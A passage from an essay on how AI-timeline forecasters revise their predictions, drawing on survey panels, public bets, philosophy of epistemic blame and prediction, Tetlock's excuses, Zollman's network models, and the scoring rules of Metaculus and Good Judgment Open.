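His explanations are specific enough for others to check. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he had often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so he should have expected low scores to climb much faster than they seemed to be climbing.

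This was probably an easy admission for Todd. His critics had accused him of expecting too much from AI, and he admitted to having expected too little. He could also point out that nearly everyone else had made the same mistake, often to a greater degree. Admitting that his critics had been right would be a harder test of his candour.

### A panel with few movers

The panel Todd joined belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public. In spring 2026, it repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Respondents answer on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

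Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so a change in membership can't explain the result. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among individuals, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level, but that band is as wide as the gap between credit cards and electricity.

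The forecast of when AGI will arrive was the institute's first answer to that question, not a revision, despite the title. The experts' median was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Together, these figures give only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different experts. A reader who compared 2050 with someone else's unconditional median would overstate or understate the disagreement.

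AI's progress in mathematics also surprised the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. At a constant yearly rate over fifteen years, that implies about a 6% chance in the first year, which is roughly when it happened.

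The revision attracted little attention. A saved copy of the Hacker News page for the Forecasting Research Institute's post shows one point and no comments. One possible reason is that the revised forecast was an average, which made it hard to accuse any particular person of flip-flopping. The changes were also small, which made them less likely to make news.

The institute had received a warmer response to an earlier correction. Critics showed that its first report on the panel had misdescribed a survey question, and the institute revised the report. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* called the change "awesome" and thanked the institute repeatedly. The critics already knew about the mistake, and experiments find that an admission gains the most trust in that situation.

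### Two sceptics

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has a reputation for resisting hype about AI. In March 2025, he bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of an AI company, that AI would not be able to write outstanding mathematics papers on its own by 2030. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms, which make Litt the judge of who has won. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted him as saying, "I now expect to lose this bet."

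The bet puts a lower limit on how far Litt changed his mind. He had offered odds of three to one, risking three dollars for every one he stood to win, which is sensible only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. Eleven months later he expected to lose, which means he was less than 50% sure of winning, so he had moved by at least 25 percentage points.

He kept his other doubts. In Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), recorded for the investment firm a16z, he called some of the new results impressive but argued that AI still struggles with intuition and building theories. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, had described his change of mind as "very interesting". Neither source shows how fellow sceptics reacted to it.

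Gary Marcus responded differently to a bigger surprise. In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Litt as saying that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought it showed little about AI in general, because Alpöge had guided Claude for months and they had relied on proof-checking software and a huge library of formal mathematics that have no equivalent in medicine or business. Marcus added that he had predicted in 2024 that methods with checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields.

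Marcus may be right not to change his forecast. New evidence should change a forecast only if it is surprising, and someone who already expected AI to excel at problems with checkable answers has less to revise than Todd did. But Marcus probably didn't expect this much. Todd reports that in 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". If Marcus meant the part about mathematics, the proof should have surprised him a great deal.

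Most of Marcus's readers seem to have agreed with him, and one popular comment asked whether a proof that no one can understand counts as a solution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took the other side in a post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name from 2021 for AI that strings words together without understanding them. Aaronson was mocking the people who still used it, but many readers missed the sarcasm and attacked him for insulting AI.

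These cases don't show which camp revises more. AI beat most forecasts in 2026, so people who had expected slow progress had more to correct. Some people have also been in both camps. Besiroglu bet on fast progress against Litt, but he and a partner had earlier bet on slow progress. One of the two conceded on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that "my AI timelines were simply too long".

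### What a number exposes

Suppose two forecasters both thought a bridge had a 40% chance of opening this year, and both now think the chance is 15%. One publishes the numbers, and the other calls an opening "unlikely" both times. Readers will see a large revision from the first forecaster and none from the second, although their beliefs are identical. If the bridge opens after all, the first forecaster will have a poor score on record. The second, who gave no number to score, can say that unlikely things sometimes happen.

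Strong wording gives a forecaster less protection, because people can still quote "pure fantasy" or "obviously not" years later. Comparative or directional claims are much safer. Marcus's prediction that mathematics would benefit more than other fields would have come true if AI had learned nothing beyond school algebra. The philosopher Dan Williams, who describes himself as a responsible sceptic, concedes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that those who expect imminent superintelligence are right about where AI is heading and seem to have the better forecasting record. He still thinks they are probably wrong about speed and scale. This is a real concession, but it is compatible with almost any rate of progress.

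People who are not sceptics also make vague forecasts, such as Patel's "better part of a decade". The sceptical essay *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, by contrast, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. If AGI arrives by then, anyone who said 50% will have given it more than 500 times as much probability as the essay did, and the essay's author will be unable to explain that away.

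A sceptic's change of position can also be hard to measure. The researcher Ege Erdil appeared with Besiroglu in a 2025 podcast episode, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, whose title implies a date of about 2055. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If both dates refer to the same milestone, his forecast moved about fifteen years earlier. But whoever wrote the episode's title may have been rounding, or using "AGI" to mean something else, so the real change may be smaller.

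### The 2022 dispute over track records

In May 2022, the AI company DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that could play video games, chat and control a robot arm. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, moved their date for an early form of AGI much earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked them for not anticipating it. Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky was claiming a great record despite having hardly any forecasts that others could score.

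Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky had claimed no such thing, and Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". Kokotajlo thought the complaint about Metaculus was fair, because Gato only combined techniques that researchers had already published. He also considered his own AGI forecasts better than the site's, but he agreed that outsiders should trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky, since neither had much of a track record.

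David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, then explained why he had moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after Gato. The site's consensus had been 2042 when he chose 2034. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games, and Gato handled both. That is a good reason to revise a forecast. But because the dates were public, Yudkowsky could laugh at how far they had shifted, while nobody could measure how far his own view had moved.

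The case for recording forecasts depends partly on how people remember old arguments. Zack Davis, another commenter, pointed out that after an event, people can easily explain why their own general outlook made it less surprising than a rival's did. For example, Paul Christiano argued in the same discussion that AI projects had grown so large that Yudkowsky's old picture of a small group suddenly overtaking the world looked less plausible than ever. The user habryka answered that OpenAI had only about thirty people when it released GPT-2, so small teams could still lead. Each could fit the same history to his own view, and Christiano concluded that such arguments are of little use until people make predictions.

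Ten months after the argument over team size, Davis counted almost 300 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had been moving away from it for a year. A claim without a probability can therefore still be open to correction, provided it is concrete enough to check.

One defence of people who keep no record is that an imprecise view can be honest. Someone may believe that AGI will probably arrive well before 2050 but have no idea what next year's systems will do. Making them name a year would only produce false precision. Scores on other questions might not help either. Kokotajlo, for example, expected to do worse than Metaculus on subjects he knew little about. The AGI questions themselves would take years to settle.

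This justifies holding a vague view, but not claiming to have been right whenever other people's forecasts move towards it. A forecaster can express great uncertainty in numbers, for instance by giving AGI a 70% chance before 2050 and spreading that chance over many years. Yudkowsky's critics had good reason to ask him for something like that, since he was comparing himself with people who had provided it.

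### Standing within a group

A group can reward revisions towards its own view even if its members judge people fairly. Suppose a group is 80% sure that a bridge will open this year. It knows that skilled forecasters are right 80% of the time and unskilled ones 60%, and that half of all forecasters are skilled. It should therefore expect 68% of skilled forecasters and 56% of unskilled ones to say yes. If it judges forecasters by their latest answer, it will think that someone who says yes has a 55% chance of being skilled, and someone who says no has a 42% chance.

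A forecaster who switches from no to yes will therefore rise in the group's estimation from 42% to 55%, and one who switches the other way will fall by as much. In a neighbouring group that is 80% sure the bridge won't open, the same changes have the opposite effects. Each group will think that people who switch to its view have learned something and that people who switch to the other view have gone wrong.

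That is a theoretical result, and there is little evidence that it happens among AI forecasters. The best documented case is from 2024, when Lifland moved his forecast to an earlier date, partly, he said, because of the people he was spending time with. Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for helping to research and write much of his November essay. Larsen may have given Patel better evidence, a friendlier audience for a change of mind, or both.

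In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco and its AI companies amplifies any concern about AI, which helps explain why so many employees changed their expectations at once. This explanation is conjecture. The employees were also watching thousands of AI agents do useful work, and would have had reason to revise without any social pressure. Lambert recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 didn't appear when predicted, but that shows only that some earlier warnings were wrong.

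The claim that groups punish members who move away from the shared view is also conjecture. In 2025, when Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, his best-known critics were opponents, not allies. The blogger Noah Smith, who often hears about the intelligence explosion in San Francisco, wrote in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that he was increasingly sceptical that it was the right thing to debate. But Smith is an economics writer with his own large readership, so he has less to lose than a junior researcher whose employer, friends and funders all expect superintelligence soon. People in that position may keep their doubts to themselves, which would leave no public record of the pressure on them.

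## What forecasters and their audiences owe each other

Readers can trust a forecaster less after a revision without thinking that anyone did something wrong. Critics who mock the forecaster usually do imply wrongdoing, and that takes a further argument, which they seldom spell out. It seems to go like this:

1. A revision shows that the earlier forecast was defective.
2. A defective forecast shows that the forecaster took too little care.
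3. People who take too little care deserve blame.

If all three premises were true, every forecaster who revised would deserve blame.

### Four engineers

Suppose four engineers each give a 70% chance that a bridge will open by June. The first drops to 30% when an inspection finds cracks that nobody could have seen earlier. The second drops to 30% after finding that a spreadsheet counted public holidays as working days. The third drops to 30% when a reporter points out that the steel supplier had publicly announced a long delay before the forecast came out. The fourth never changes the figure and, when the bridge is still shut at the end of June, says that "open" only meant structurally complete.

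| Engineer | Was the forecast defective? | Did the engineer take too little care? | Is blame fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | No, if 70% fitted the evidence at the time | No | No |
| Spreadsheet error | Yes | Depends on the checks | Only if the checks were poor |
| Ignored notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, and more if people relied on the forecast |
| Redefined question | Unclear, since a 30% chance often comes up | Unclear | Yes, for the redefinition |

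The first engineer is a counterexample to the first premise. Well-judged forecasts of 70% can fall to 30% as often as three times in seven if the other four rise to 100%, because the average is then still 70%. A critic would need to examine many of this engineer's forecasts to show that they fall too often.

The second premise fails if reasonable checks missed the spreadsheet error. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, interviewed 21 forecasting experts about the harm forecasts can do. They suggest that forecasters may be responsible for harm caused by negligence in collecting data or building a model, but not if they took all reasonable precautions. Courts judge medical malpractice similarly. What counts as reasonable depends on the stakes. An engineer forecasting for a city's emergency services should have a colleague check the spreadsheet,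 while one guessing for a local newsletter probably doesn't need to.

The engineer who missed the supplier's notice did take too little care. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) is the classic treatment of such cases. His shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought the shipowner would be just as guilty if the ship arrived safely as if it sank. In a second example, people accuse their neighbours of a crime on poor evidence, and the accusation happens to be true. Clifford wrote that the accusers "would not be innocent, they would only be not found out".

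Clifford judges people by how they handled the evidence they had, so his standard protects careful forecasters as well as condemning careless ones. The third engineer would have been careless even if the bridge had opened in June, but is less culpable than the shipowner, who had doubts and stifled them.

People often judge by the outcome anyway. In 2009, an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy, and a court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the reassurance residents had received. An appeal court cleared the scientists. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues describe the scientists as victims of bad moral luck, meaning that people judged them partly on something they couldn't control. The case was about what the experts had told the public about the risk, which people can fairly hold them to, but one of the interviewees recalled that Italy had jailed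 forecasters for failing to forecast the earthquake.

Epistemic responsibility is what others can fairly expect of a person in forming, stating and correcting beliefs. The philosopher Lorraine Code stresses in *Epistemic Responsibility* (1987) that people get much of their knowledge from one another. They can't check most of it themselves, so they have a legitimate interest in how carefully others inquire.

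The fourth engineer is the hardest case for the argument that forecasters deserve blame only for revising. If we accepted it, we would have to blame the engineer who responded to the inspection and excuse the one who hid a miss.

### How far a prediction commits the forecaster

A critic could reply that anyone who said the bridge would open in June told people something false, however careful they were. Whether that complaint is fair depends on how firmly the forecaster spoke.

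In *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, Benton and Turri (2014) place predictions on a scale of commitment. A guess needs no evidence and earns no credit even if it turns out right. A prediction needs enough evidence to make the event more likely than not, and earns partial credit. A flat assertion requires knowledge, and a guarantee requires knowing that one knows. Speakers earn more credit as they move up the scale but also have more to lose. On this view, a forecaster who made a prediction on good evidence broke no rule if it failed, but one who guaranteed the result without being in a position to do so broke a rule.

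The wording matters because people can predict something by asserting it. In *On Predicting*, Cariani points out that "I predict that she will win but I don't know that she will" sounds fine, while "She will win but I don't know that she will" sounds wrong. He concludes that "I predict" makes a weaker claim than a plain "will", which is usually an assertion. Philosophers disagree about this, but forecasters who want their statements to be read as predictions would be wise to avoid a plain "will".

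Cariani also thinks Benton and Turri's standard for predictions is slightly too strict. A football fan can properly predict that Spain will win the World Cup as long as Spain is more likely to win than each relevant alternative. The fan doesn't have to think Spain is more likely to win than all the other teams combined. By the same reasoning, a forecaster may predict the most likely year for an event even if the event will probably happen in some other year.

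The relevant alternatives depend on what the audience wants to know. In the earlier bridge example, year 1 was the most likely single year for the opening, at 25%, but the chance of opening after year 4 was 30%. A forecast of "year 1" would therefore have misled a ferry company choosing between a short lease and a long one. The title *AI 2027* raised the same problem. The year 2027 was defensible as a prediction among single years, but many readers wanted to know whether the event would come soon or much later.

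A forecaster who states a probability makes a more precise commitment. By saying "There is a 70% chance that the bridge will open", they commit to believing that figure and having evidence that supports it, but not to the bridge opening. Readers can fairly complain if the belief or the evidence is missing.

### Blame and lower trust

Philosophers disagree about what it means to blame someone, such as a careless forecaster, for a belief. *Epistemic Blame*, Cameron Boult's survey of the subject, distinguishes blaming someone from merely judging that they did badly. Some philosophers think blame involves resentment or indignation, and others think it comes from an unmet desire for the person to have believed responsibly. Boult himself thinks that members of a community expect one another to be reliable and intend to trust one another's word. On his view, we blame someone when we change those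 expectations and intentions because they have fallen short, typically by trusting them less.

Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, replies that trusting someone less is a way of preventing harm, not a form of blame. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Greco, an elderly woman with senility falls for an email scam. Her child doesn't blame her but will check her next investment tip. Heil compares this to taking away a driving licence, which German courts can do whether or not the driver was at fault. *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification* makes a similar objection, that Boult's account can't separate people who deserve blame from people with an excuse. Boult answers that only a culpable failing shows how a person regards the people who depend on their word.

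Heil's account fits forecasting better, since readers in the earlier model of 200 forecasters were right to trust revisers less even though nobody was at fault. Heil thinks a loss of trust is appropriate only if the failing gives reason to expect more failings, only on the topics it bears on, and only while its cause lasts. An engineer who fixes the spreadsheet and has a colleague test it should therefore regain most of the trust lost through the error, but one who keeps ignoring suppliers' notices should not. Heil also says that an isolated failing by an ordinary person is no reason to trust them less. That seems slightly too generous, because one revision can be weak evidence about skill, though it justifies only a small change in trust.

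Another theory in Boult's survey, by Adam Piovarchy, is that blaming people trains them to respond to reasons, because they dislike being blamed. If that is what blame is for, blaming the engineer who responded to the inspection does harm, because it teaches forecasters to ignore inspections. Blame for the missed notice or the redefined question would teach something useful.

Critics may also lack the standing to blame a forecaster. The survey lists hypocrisy as one possible reason, so a pundit who quietly drops failed predictions has little standing to blame someone who reports theirs. The pundit's criticism may still be correct, and even a critic with no forecasting record can find a real error in a model, which the forecaster should correct.

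### Four duties

Forecasters who change their minds have a duty to revise the forecast, announce the change, keep the old forecast visible, and tell the people who relied on it. An engineer who quietly replaces 70% with 30% on a website has done only the first of these.

A forecaster should keep the published figure in line with what they believe for as long as readers can reasonably take the forecast as current. This duty need not last indefinitely, because the forecaster can end it by marking the forecast as closed on a certain date.

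Forecasters like Bob, who announced a 70% chance of a recession while believing 50%, break this rule. Basu (2024), in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, discusses philosophers who defend in print positions they don't hold. Alexandra Plakias had argued that this is permissible, partly because a rule requiring belief would favour authors who are easily convinced. Basu answers that readers assume authors are sincere. An author with private doubts has reasons for them, and readers don't get that evidence. Bob likewise withholds whatever changed his mind.

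The case against Bob is stronger than the case against the philosophers. Will Fleisher allows authors to advocate a theory they doubt, but requires them to believe the claims they offer as evidence. Other people will use a published probability as evidence, so Bob fails even this more permissive test.

Basu doesn't want to silence authors who have doubts, so she adopts Joshua Habgood-Coote's proposal to separate the roles an author can play. A guarantor vouches for the claims in a paper, while a contributor has only added something to the project. Forecasters can do much the same by labelling a figure as a model's output and giving their own estimate beside it.

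Forecasters who revise too little in good faith need to notice their errors before they can admit them. *Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines humility as being suitably attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. One of its examples is an associate dean who is aware of a limitation but doesn't own it. He knows he is terrible at calculating budgets, but when he overspends, he blames his staff or the recession.

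This differs from being modest or indifferent to fame. Whitcomb and colleagues also describe Professor P, a brilliant philosopher who cares only about knowledge and not about impressing anyone, yet still tries to justify or explain away his mistakes. So concern for reputation is not the only thing that stops people from admitting errors.

People can also dwell too much on their limitations, which Whitcomb and colleagues call servility. An engineer who apologises for responding to an inspection admits to a fault that didn't exist. Forecasters should say whether they changed a forecast because of new evidence ("the inspection found cracks") or because of their own mistake ("I counted the holidays wrongly"). Baehr (2022), one of Whitcomb's co-authors, argues that owning a limitation is interpersonal. If he is right, a forecaster who admits an error only in private has not fully owned it.

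**Keeping the old forecast visible.** Anyone who makes a prediction invites others to check it later. Cariani builds this into his rule that people may predict something only if there is a serious possibility that evidence will settle it. He notes that "I predict that Sam still plays basketball" sounds odd from someone looking at an old team photograph, but fine from someone on the way to a reunion. Fuentes, in *Predictive Illocutions and Conversational Scores*, compares a prediction to a bet. The prediction adds to the conversation only a record that the speaker made it, and does not establish that the event will happen.

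Forecasters who delete or reword the record therefore remove what earned them attention. They can still change the question if the old one was badly worded. The fourth engineer could fairly say, "The bridge didn't open by June, so my forecast missed. I now think structural completion is a better question, and here is my forecast for that."

When forecasters revise a forecast, they should directly tell the people who relied on it, because a public correction may not reach someone who has already acted. Suppose a ferry company plans to sell its boats in May because an engineer has forecast that a bridge will open in June. The engineer learns in March that June is now unlikely but says nothing until July. The company sells the boats and then has to hire others at £50,000 a month.

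The harm the engineer did is the difference between what happened and what would otherwise have happened. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues apply this test to the decision to publish a forecast, but it also applies to staying silent. If the company would have kept its boats had it heard the news in March, the engineer's silence caused the loss. The engineer would then be responsible for that loss, even if blameless for the original forecast.

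The interviews show why the duty to tell people grows with the stakes. One expert said that women who use short-term contraceptives can face unplanned pregnancies if a poor forecast leaves clinics without supplies. Another described billions of dollars' worth of servers that stood unused because a company had misjudged demand. One interviewee advised focusing "on the tigers and not the mice". The researchers interviewed only 21 people, chosen for their expertise, so the interviews can't show how common such harm is.

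When a forecast changes, forecasters can warn only the users they know about. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues propose publishing a short document with each forecast that describes its data, assumptions and uncertainty, and names a contact for concerns. Clients who depend on the forecast could then identify themselves to the forecaster. The forecaster should contact those clients directly and give everyone else a correction at least as prominent as the original. By that standard, the *AI 2027* team added its prominent note about the title too late.

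Most interviewees thought users share the responsibility. One complained that people ignore the range around the single number. A ferry company that sells every boat because of a 70% forecast is accepting a 30% chance of needing them, and can't blame the engineer for that risk. People who pass forecasts on should keep the probability and any conditions attached, and if they reported the old figure prominently, they should report the new one. If a journalist turns "most likely year" into "the year it will happen", the forecaster can't correct that error by revising the forecast.

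### Telling revision from evasion

After a failed prediction, an honest explanation and an excuse can sound alike. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on two decades of forecasts by 284 political experts and listed seven defences they used when their predictions failed. The examples and tests below apply his list to the bridge.

| Defence | What an engineer might say | When it is fair |
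|---|---|---|
| The condition wasn't met | "I assumed there would be night shifts." | The original forecast stated the condition. |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen the strike." | The original probability left room for surprises. |
| Almost right | "It was one signature short of opening." | Other evidence shows how close it came. |
| Only the timing was off | "It will open next year." | The engineer counts the first date as a miss. |
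| The world is unpredictable | "Construction is chaos." | The original forecast was suitably uncertain. |
| The right mistake | "Better to prepare too early." | The engineer had said the forecast leaned that way. |
| Bad luck | "The 30% chance came up." | Such chances come up about 30% of the time. |

Any of these defences can be true, but Tetlock found that experts used them selectively. Experts whose forecasts had failed favoured them more than those whose forecasts had succeeded, and few successful forecasters volunteered that they had almost been wrong. Tetlock had also asked experts in advance how much a given outcome should change their views. When the outcome went against them, they changed their views less than they had said they should.

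Readers can apply the same check to a single forecaster. If the engineer blames a strike for a bridge's late opening, readers can check whether the engineer also credited good luck when an earlier bridge opened on time.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered another test in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory from awkward evidence by adding an assumption, provided it made new predictions and some of them came true. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed an unseen planet, worked out where to look and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some proposed another planet, Vulcan. That was a reasonable guess at first, but it became a poor one as searches failed to confirm the planet existed.

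An ad hoc repair protects the theory without predicting anything new. The Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse, whom Code wrote about, made an extreme one. To reconcile geology with Genesis, he proposed that God had created the rocks with the fossils already in them, so no fossil could count as evidence against his proposal.

People who publish AI timelines can most easily defend a missed forecast by saying "only the timing was off", and Lakatos's test helps to judge that defence. An engineer who moves an opening to next year should also say what must happen by March for the new date to hold. The *AI 2027* team risked being proved wrong in this way with its later forecasts, and looked for faults in its model after the surprise of November 2026. A forecaster who moves the date every year and names no earlier sign that could count against it is closer to Gosse, whose theory no evidence could refute.

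### The case for some stubbornness

A community in which everyone revises promptly can still go wrong. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two theories, test the one they favour, share the results and update correctly. When everyone saw everyone else's results, an unlucky early run could lead the whole group to drop the better theory. Because nobody tested it again, the group never discovered its mistake.

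As a simplified example, suppose an old method of forecasting bridge openings works 50% of the time, and a new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. Three engineers think the two rates are equally likely, and each tries the new method three times. Suppose the true rate is 60%. If the engineers pool their nine results, they will all give up the better method after seeing fewer than five successes, which happens 27% of the time. If each looks only at their own three results and gives up after fewer than two successes, each has a 35% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only 4%. Any engineer who continues can later collect enough evidence to persuade the others to return to the new method.

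Not pooling is a disadvantage if the new method is worse, because at least one engineer will then still be using it after the first trials 73% of the time, compared with 27% if the engineers pool their results.

Zollman found that scientists with more extreme initial beliefs could protect a group in the same way as limited communication, because they took longer to give up. He gave the real example of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers abandoned the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it took about thirty years to recover. But Zollman also found that a group with both extreme beliefs and little communication could stay divided for a very long time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, such as when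 the theories perform almost equally well or each test is small.

Long-range forecasting of new technology is probably hard in this sense, so the argument deserves weight there. It supports maintaining several approaches, but not publishing a probability the forecaster no longer believes.

The scientists in Zollman's model test whichever theory they think is better, so they stop working on a theory when they lose confidence in it. Real people can keep working on an idea they think is probably wrong. Fleisher calls the attitude they need endorsement. As Basu describes it, people who endorse an idea defend it and build their research on it, without having to believe it. A researcher in 1960 could have said, "I give bacteria a 10% chance, and I'm going to study them because almost nobody else is." Lakatos similarly thought scientists could rationally stick with a theory that was doing badly,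 as long as they admitted its poor record and didn't deceive themselves about the risk.

Overconfidence may well be what keeps unpopular research going, since few people will spend ten years on an idea they give a 10% chance, and few funders will pay them to. But that is a reason for funders to support some long shots openly, rather than for researchers to exaggerate their chances. If researchers have to say 60% to win a grant for a 10% idea, funders can't tell which unpopular ideas are the most promising, and a doctor who believes the 60% may treat patients based on it.

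## Scoring rules that pay for timely revision

Forecasters who lose standing each time they revise have a reason to delay revising, whatever duty they have to their readers. A score can give them a reason to revise at once if it depends on how long an outdated forecast stays up. But even a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards honesty only at the times when forecasts are scored, and some contests score them at only one time.

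### Once or every day

Suppose a forecaster has published a 30% chance that a bridge will open by a fixed date. With 100 days to go, the forecaster comes to believe the chance is 80%. If only the first forecast counts, revising does not improve the score. If only the last forecast counts, the forecaster can leave 30% up until the evening before the deadline, when the answer may be obvious, and still score as well as someone who revised at once.

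Scoring the forecast in place each day and averaging the scores avoids both problems. If a forecaster believes 80% and reports q, the expected Brier score for that day is (q − 0.8)² + 0.16. The table gives the expected scores if that belief doesn't change (lower is better).

| What the forecaster does | First forecast only | Last forecast only | Average over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 80% at once | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
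| Reports 55% throughout | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Adds ten points now and every 20 days, up to 80% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Stays at 30% for 80 days, then reports 80% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Stays at 30% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Under daily scoring, each extra day at 30% adds 0.25 more to the penalty than a day at 80%. The days already spent at 30% stay in the average whatever the forecaster does next, so defending the old number can't improve their scores. Spreading the change over 80 days, as Bob did with his recession forecast, adds as much to the penalty as stopping at 55%.

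Scoring the last forecast also makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. In 2023, according to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, Metaculus's track-record page by default scored forecasts at the moment a question was settled, which gave a better Brier score than scoring them at all times.

Scoring only an early forecast rewards judgement rather than spare time. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) recorded everyone's forecasts on 17 January and used only those to rank contestants and divide $10,000. Metaculus concedes that under its usual daily scoring, someone with good judgement can score poorly by forgetting to update, and it has considered ranking people by the forecast they hold a tenth of the way through a question. An early snapshot is the better way to find good forecasters, but readers who want a current forecast need people whose scores depend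 on keeping their forecasts up to date.

### What the platforms do now

Two of the best-known public sites score forecasts over time. The table is based on Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

| | Good Judgment Open | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Basic score | Brier, from 0 to 2 (lower is better) | Logarithmic (higher is better) |
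| An unchanged forecast | Counts each day until the forecaster replaces it | Counts every moment until the forecaster replaces it |
| Comparison with others | Score minus the crowd's median score, times the share of days with a forecast | "Peer" score: average difference from everyone else's score |
| A skipped question | Adds 0 to the ranking score | Adds 0 to the tournament score |
| An event that ends the question early | The average covers only the days before it | The remaining time counts as 0 |

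Metaculus also has a "Baseline" score, which gives 0 for a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question and 100 for a perfect forecast. In its example, a question stays open for five days and the answer is yes. A forecaster skips the first day (0), says 40% on the second (−32), raises it to 70% on the third (+49), leaves it there on the fourth (+49) and raises it to 80% on the fifth (+68). The average over the five days is +27, compared with about −26 if the forecaster had stayed at 40%.

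Good Judgment Open doesn't let people withdraw a forecast, because they might withdraw one that was about to score badly. It encourages them to update "no matter how wrong you think previous forecasts might be". Metaculus now allows withdrawal, and *The state of Metaculus* recommends it to people who don't want to keep updating. Good Judgment Open's ban protects the record, but it also leaves up old forecasts from people who have stopped following the question, and readers can't tell these from forecasts that people have deliberately left unchanged.

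### When an event can end the question early

Daily averages can reward dishonesty if the number of days depends on the outcome. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that Good Judgment Open's rule has this flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister will resign in two weeks' time, and otherwise the minister will certainly stay for the rest of the year. If the minister resigns, those two weeks make up the whole average. If not, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports q for the two weeks and zero afterwards therefore expects a score of

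0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q².

This is lowest when q is about 74%. Someone who believes 10% has an expected score of 0.026 if they say 74% and 0.081 if they say 10%. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't help, because the forecaster doesn't control it. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The crowd's early probabilities were too high, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately.

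Metaculus prevents this by fixing the weight of each day in advance. If a one-year question ends after two weeks, the other fifty weeks count as zeros. The first two weeks therefore make up 2/52 of the average whether or not the question ends early, and 10% is again the best report. The drawback is that people who were right about an early event get surprisingly small scores, which Metaculus has to explain.

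Impatient forecasters may still exaggerate. If an event can happen at any time before a deadline, forecasters may earn points for a yes as early as next week but must wait until the deadline to earn points for a no. One leading forecaster on another site, CSET-Foretell, expected many points if the US government sued a big technology company soon. The question would probably take five years to resolve as no, and by then, he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

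Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, looked for this effect among 202 Metaculus users. Some questions had a set date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election. Others could end early with a yes, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve parliament before his term ended. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% when the date was set and 79% when the event could come early. The difference remained after they compared each forecaster's own forecasts on the two types of question and balanced the topics.

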